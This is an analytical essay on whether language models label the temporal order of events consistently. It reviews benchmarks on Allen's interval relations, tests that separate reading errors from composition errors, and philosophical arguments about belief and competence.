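Suppose a model gives equal probability to three orders of events: storm, power cut, evacuation; power cut, evacuation, storm; and evacuation, storm, power cut. The storm comes before the power cut in two of the three orders, so "before" has a probability of 2/3. The probability is also 2/3 that the power cut came before the evacuation, and that the evacuation came before the storm. If the model gives the most probable answer for each pair, its answers will form a cycle even though its probabilities are coherent.

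The cycle is even the best answer for getting as many labels right as possible. Two of its three labels are correct whichever order is true. The best consistent answer is any one of the three orders, which gets all three labels right if that order is true and one right under each of the other two, an average of 1.67.

Sakhawat and colleagues instructed their models to choose the most plausible relation whenever the passage doesn't state one, and stories often don't say when an event ended. Some of the violations in their results could therefore come from guesses about relations the passage leaves open. Letting the models answer "unclear" would help to identify these violations.

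### Do models know the rules?

The best way to test whether a model can apply the rules is to ask about them without a story. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) gave 32 models written definitions of a set of relations and asked questions such as which relations are possible between x and z if x overlaps y and y overlaps z. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right relations. Allen's thirteen relations allow 8,191 possible lists, so a random guess is very unlikely to be correct.

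The questions include 195 about Allen's relations. Of these, 169 are about compositions, 13 are about converses, and 13 are about which relations can turn directly into one another when an event shifts or stretches in time. GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, got 193, 193 and 192 right in three runs. Only one of its seven mistakes was about a composition. Its 506 correct answers to 507 composition questions across the runs are strong evidence that the model has learned the rules.

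However, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original argument, may have contradicted itself because it was missing a rule. On the simplest set of relations, where one point in time is earlier than another, later, or the same, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 10 of 15 questions right, while about half of the models got all 15. Told that x and y are the same point, and that y and z are too, it answered that x could be earlier than z, later than z, or the same point. This mistake about "same" doesn't show how GPT-3.5 would have handled "before", though.

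One wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a rule. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, answered that if x is later than y and y is later than z, then x could stand in any relation to z. Cohn and Blackwell see this as a lack of understanding of transitivity. But it was Kimi K2's only mistake on the 15 questions, so it must have answered the corresponding question about "earlier" correctly, which makes the mistake look more like a slip than a missing rule.

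Models also seem to work out many of the answers instead of just remembering Allen's published table. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 hardly changed when Cohn and Blackwell replaced the relation names with nonsense words. But working out an answer takes many tokens. GPT-5 averaged 4,149 tokens per question and got 90% of the whole benchmark right, including its spatial questions, while GPT-5.1 averaged 24 tokens and got 22%. A model that can derive a rule when it reasons at length may therefore break the same rule when it labels each pair immediately.

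Many of the mistakes on composition questions would not lead to contradictions. In 28 of the 33 settings that Cohn and Blackwell tested (32 models, one of them at two levels of effort), the model left out possible relations more often than it added impossible ones. A model that follows too strict a rule will exclude some correct answers, but the labels it gives will still be consistent with each other.

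A model can do well on these questions and still label a story very inconsistently. In *QSTRBench*, the model is given two premises together and has to say what follows from them. In an article with 25 events, 2,300 triples have to be consistent, and the model isn't told which relations to combine. DeepSeek-R1 got 72% of the benchmark right and was among the ten best models, but when Eirew and colleagues asked it about one pair of events at a time, its labels contained many contradictions.

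### Do models know what the labels mean?

In *ChronoSense*, Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) gave models the start and end years of two real events, such as the fourth cholera pandemic (1863 to 1875) and World War II (1939 to 1945), and asked a true-or-false question about one of Allen's relations. To answer, a model only has to know what the relation means and compare four years. It doesn't have to read a story or combine relations.

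GPT-4o got 87% of these questions right without worked examples and 95% with three. Without examples, only one of the other six models, GPT-4o-mini at 72%, scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. All six date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o did worst on the "equals" relation, at 69%, although the question only requires checking that both years match.

Some models also did better on a relation than on its converse. Mixtral got 90% of the "before" questions right but 78% of the "after" questions, and 74% for "meets" but 59% for "met by". "A before B" and "B after A" describe the same situation, so a model that has learned both labels well should do about equally well on them. A model that has learned one label poorly could produce converse violations even if it interprets the story correctly. The scores are averages, though, and don't show whether Mixtral gave contradictory answers about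 the same two events.

Hiding the names of the events lowered GPT-4o's score from 87% to 78%, and most of the other models with a valid comparison also did worse. Islakoglu and Kalo suggest that models partly rely on remembered facts about the events instead of the years in the question. That seems plausible for GPT-4o, but the results for weaker models are harder to interpret because several often failed to answer "true" or "false". Unusable answers may explain why Mixtral scored only 35% without names, well below chance.

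The year is also a coarse unit for these labels. If one event ended in 1875 and another began in 1875, they may have met, overlapped or been months apart. Islakoglu and Kalo list this kind of confusion among the causes of error. A model that answers "false" to "meets" in such a case may still understand the label.

### Reading or composing?

Sakhawat and colleagues tested directly whether models fail to combine relations they already have. Suppose a model correctly puts the storm before the power cut and the power cut before the evacuation, but gets the relation between the storm and the evacuation wrong. Its two correct answers imply the right label, so it has failed to compose them. If it instead misplaces the evacuation relative to both other events, it lacks a premise it needs, and the problem is in reading the text.

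For each pair of events that a model got wrong, the test checks whether the model correctly labelled both pairs linking those events to some third event, and whether those two labels leave only one possible relation for the original pair. On average, 88.7% of the pairs in a narrative passage follow from two other gold labels in a single step, so there are many opportunities to find such cases.

Sakhawat and colleagues found that few errors on distant pairs were failures to compose relations, though before running the models they had predicted a large share would be. For events at least two sentences apart, the right label followed from DeepSeek's own correct answers in only 4.4% of its errors, and in at most 2.8% for the other three usable models. As a control, they ran the same check on pairs the models got right, and there the label followed from the model's other correct answers 66.2%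 to 78.1% of the time. The low rates for errors therefore don't reflect a general shortage of usable premises. They conclude that the models' main problem is reading the relations out of the text, not composing them.

This contrast looks stronger than it is because pairs that the model left blank count as errors. The table shows results for pairs at any distance. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

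| Model | Path exists when the model is right | Path exists when it is wrong or blank | Blanks as a share of errors | Most that wrong answers with a path could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.1% | 4.1% | 73% | 15% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 73.2% | 2.5% | 80% | 12% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 70.8% | 1.3% | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 66.2% | 1.9% | 82% | 11% |

Most of the errors are therefore blanks, which usually occur because the parser discarded a row. That row also contained the model's other answers about how the same event relates to others in the story, so the premises tend to disappear together with the conclusion. This makes a formatting mistake look like a failure to understand the story.

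The last column gives an upper limit that allows for this. DeepSeek left 40.0% of all pairs blank and got 14.8% wrong, for a total error rate of 54.8%. A path existed for 4.1% of those errors, or 2.2% of all pairs. Even if all of these were wrong answers rather than blanks, they would make up 2.2/14.8, or 15%, of DeepSeek's wrong answers. That is several times the published figure but still far below 78.1%, so the main finding holds.

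The control has a weakness too. Correct answers come disproportionately from short, easy passages, where neighbouring answers are also likely to be correct. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within the same passage would show how much of the contrast comes from some passages being easier than others.

The test also overlaps with the violation count. When a model mislabels a pair even though its correct answers for the other two pairs allow only the right label, the three labels form a violation, so a model with very few violations must have very few of these failures. DeepSeek's low figure is therefore partly another measure of its consistency. A model that combines relations well but from a wrong starting point would get the same result.

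A model can also combine information wrongly before it writes any label. Suppose the story places an inspection "twelve days after" the evacuation and the clinic's reopening "two weeks after" the inspection. The model has to add the two intervals to place the reopening. If it adds them wrongly and puts the reopening on the wrong side of some other event, its labels may still all fit one timeline. The test would count this as a reading problem, although the model understood each sentence and only added the intervals wrongly.

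Other results do support the conclusion about reading. When a story told two events in reverse order, about three quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini followed the order of the telling, compared with 47% for Qwen. A model that follows the order of the telling has misread a flashback, and better knowledge of composition rules wouldn't help. Sakhawat and colleagues also found that errors cluster around particular events. In passages with at least five errors, the event with the most errors was involved in 31% of DeepSeek's errors on average. With 17 events, the average event would be involved in about 12%. We would expect this pattern if the model puts one event in the wrong place, although discarded rows could produce a similar pattern if the count includes blanks.

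### Defining a concept and using it

A model might know a rule and still not understand it as a person does. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about concepts in general. It argues that we trust exams for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can almost certainly recognise one. The paper calls a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person who understands the concept would answer all of them correctly. Its term "potemkin understanding", named after the Potemkin village, a façade with nothing behind it, describes a model that answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere.

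In one published example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. A model would fail in the same way on event relations if it stated that "before" is transitive, labelled three events in a cycle, and agreed when asked that the labels can't all be true.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They were also wrong in about 28% of their judgements of whether something was an example. The paper reports this rate as 55% because it doubles the share of wrong answers, so that 100% would mean guessing.

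Mancoridis and colleagues also measured how often models contradict themselves. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The reported scores are doubled, and halving them gives disagreement rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. In another test, models wrote answers to their own questions, some deliberately wrong, and then graded them. o3-mini's grades were wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. A model can therefore be almost perfectly coherent on one check and do poorly on another, which is a good reason not to treat a low rate of transitivity violations as a general measure of understanding.

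The argument is weakest in its claim about people. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Both objections seem right. Mancoridis and colleagues do give examples of failures they think no one who understood the concept would make, and they found that requiring several correct uses as well as a definition improved later performance only modestly. The post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. But without human scores, we can't tell how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models than in people.

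It is also possible to use a rule without being able to state it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) gives the example of a five-year-old who speaks very well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Such a child may put the events of a story in order without being able to state that "before" is transitive. So answering questions about abstract rules correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to understand the order of events in a story.

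The claim that people who know a rule apply it is especially doubtful for transitivity. Almost everyone would agree that "before" is transitive, but applying the rule to hundreds of pairs takes bookkeeping as well as understanding. The *TLEX* study found contradictions in about a third of the human-annotated texts it tested. If a single violation proved a lack of understanding, many of the annotators who produced the gold labels would not understand transitivity either.

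### Beliefs and slips

Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret someone as having beliefs unless most of those beliefs are consistent with one another. Believing that the storm came before the power cut involves rejecting the claim that the power cut came first. If a model gives both answers, depending on how we ask, there may be no fact about which order it believes. On this view, a high rate of violations suggests that the model has no beliefs about the order of events, which is worse than having mistaken ones.

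This fits the extreme cases well. When Mistral-Nemo was asked about a pair of events in both directions, its two answers failed to match almost as often as random labels would, so it seems pointless to ask what order it thought the events came in. DeepSeek's answers nearly always matched. A quarter of its answers were wrong, but most of them fit a single timeline that we can identify, so "mistaken belief" is at least a useful description.

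The view is less helpful for the models in between, because it doesn't specify how much consistency is enough. Consistency also isn't sufficient for understanding, since a program that always answers "before" is perfectly consistent without reading the story. The view does support comparing a model's violation rate with the rate expected from chance. A model with a view of the whole story could still produce an isolated cycle in an article with 25 events, but its violation rate would not be close to chance.

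The opposing position treats contradictions as slips. It relies on a distinction from linguistics between competence, the knowledge someone draws on, and performance, what they say. A person who knows how to add can still get a long sum wrong. The distinction's meaning is less clear for a language model. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) noted that there was no generally accepted framework for studying competence in these models, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the question of whether the distinction applies to them.

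Unless we require independent evidence that a model is competent, we can excuse any failure as a slip. We now have evidence that at least one model knows the rules, since GPT-5.2 got almost every composition right. We have no such evidence for GPT-3.5, so Wei and colleagues may have been right about the model they tested. But GPT-3.5's very low accuracy is much stronger evidence that it couldn't do the task than a few contradictions in ten articles are.

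People who make a slip can also usually correct it once someone points it out. Fan and Strube came close to testing this with a correction step, in which a trained Llama model revised its own contradictory answers. The revised answers were more consistent but no more accurate. Someone who had merely slipped would probably have reread the text and changed the wrong answer. The model could evidently find labels that were consistent with each other, but it was no better at identifying which of its answers the text supported.
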